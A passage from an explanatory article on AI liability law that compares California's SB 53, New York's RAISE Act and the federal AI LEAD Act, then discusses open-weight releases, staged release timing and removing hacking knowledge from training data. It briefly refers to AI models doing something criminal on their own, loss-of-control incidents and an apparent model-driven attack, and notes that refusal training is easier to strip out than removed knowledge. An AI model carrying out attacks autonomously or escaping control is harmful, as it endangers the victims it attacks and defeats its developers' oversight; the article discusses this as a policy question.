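| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Up to $1m per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | Up to $1m, then $3m for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
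| AI LEAD Act | Victims and governments | Damages and civil penalties | Bill in Congress |

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier, more liability-focused California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Ramakrishnan points out that both state laws cover models that do something criminal on their own, and SB 53 mentions cyberattacks specifically. But SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It generally requires a company to report a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. The Hugging Face attack seems to fall short of both thresholds, and California's two claims against OpenAI rest on older laws.

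SB 53 also lets developers write their own safety policies, so a company can lower its risk of a penalty by promising less. The law's main benefit may be indirect, because a jury in a negligence case can compare the published policies and see which company did less than the others.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court for defective designs or missing warnings. A deployer could be liable too, for example if it substantially changed the system. The bill would help families like those suing OpenAI over chatbots more than it would help a company attacked by an unreleased model. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

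Other proposals would weaken state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a law fellow who supported a ban because differing state liability rules could burden small developers. His concern about differing rules is fair, but a ban with no federal law to replace them would leave victims worse off. The effect of any federal override would also depend heavily on its wording, since it could replace only state reporting duties or also stop injured people from suing under state law.

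### Open-weight models

A developer that learns of misuse after releasing a model's weights can only warn people and publish a safer version that nobody has to use. Model-sharing sites can remove the file, and cloud companies can stop renting computers to customers they suspect, but neither can stop someone from running a copy on a private machine. Potential victims are then best placed to act, because they can fix their software before somebody attacks it.

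The timing of a release therefore matters. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic gave one powerful model to selected organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. A developer of open-weight models could do the same and publish the weights some months later, after the hospital has had time to patch its systems.

Some reformers want developers to be strictly liable for malicious use of open weights. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its model to build a biological weapon. He accepts that it couldn't be liable if its release merely helped rivals catch up and made another lab hurry. Ramakrishnan is concerned that strict liability would ignore how open models also help defenders and independent safety researchers. Once criminals can get similar abilities elsewhere, one more open model may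 help defenders more than attackers.

A developer might remove dangerous abilities from an open-weight model even if it had little reason to fear a lawsuit. Suppose a Chinese lab leaves material about cyberattacks out of a model's training data, so the model scores 70 per cent on a hacking test instead of 85. An American victim would struggle to collect damages from the lab because, as Weil acknowledges, a treaty under which China would enforce such judgments may not be feasible. But the lab might have done this to reassure foreign customers or avoid trouble with governments, or because its staff thought it was the right thing to do.

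The model in this example would still be good at hacking. Removing training material should be harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because undoing it means restoring the missing knowledge rather than just removing the refusals. But plenty of hacking material is public, so the knowledge may be easy to restore. Researchers could measure how much extra training it takes to bring the score back to 85 per cent. If a hobbyist can do it in an afternoon, the removal barely slows a serious attacker, while hospital staff who use the model as released have lost some of its help.
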